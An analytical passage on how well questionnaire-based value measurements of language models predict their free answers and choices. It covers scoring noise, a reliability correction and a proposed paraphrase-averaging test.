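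The figures for free answers depend heavily on the program that identifies values in the text. Of the five scoring methods that Chetvergov and colleagues tried, one detected no value in almost half the answers, while another detected several in 96 per cent of them. No configuration met their standard for coverage in all four collections, so they treat the profile correlations as exploratory. But noisy scoring alone can't easily explain the questionnaire's result, because ratings of concrete responses reached a correlation of 0.43 with the same kind of free answers. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, since they concerned the same situations as the free answers and went through the same scoring program.

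The models' behaviour also showed clear continuity. In ten configurations, ratings predicted choices well enough to pass all of Chetvergov and colleagues' checks. All 17 configurations that qualified for another test preferred their own earlier answer to the alternatives. That preference may come from a model recognizing its own style rather than from a value, but it is still evidence against each answer being made up from scratch.

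Neither study tested an average over paraphrases. Song and colleagues used the original items with the scale in two orders, and Chetvergov and colleagues sent each prompt once at temperature zero. The weak transfer could therefore partly reflect the wording effects that averaging is supposed to remove. The usual correction for noise gives a rough limit on how much this could matter. If the correlation of 0.74 between the two forms of the questionnaire is a fair estimate of its reliability, removing all the noise from the questionnaire would raise the correlation with replies from 0.31 to only

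$$\frac{0.31}{\sqrt{0.74}} \approx 0.36.$$

The two forms have similar content, so 0.74 may overstate the reliability, but even with a reliability of 0.50 the corrected figure would be 0.44. Measuring the replies better could raise the corrected figure further, but more paraphrases of the questionnaire would not improve that measurement.

A researcher could test directly whether the versions measure the same value, with fairly little work. The test would involve writing thirty checked paraphrases of each item in Schwartz's questionnaire, drawing sets of different sizes, and plotting each set's correlation with the value ranking from the model's replies. A rise from about 0.31 to about 0.36 would mean that averaging had removed noise and done little else. If a few indirect wordings predicted the replies better than the average of all thirty, that would be good reason to think the versions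 measured different things.
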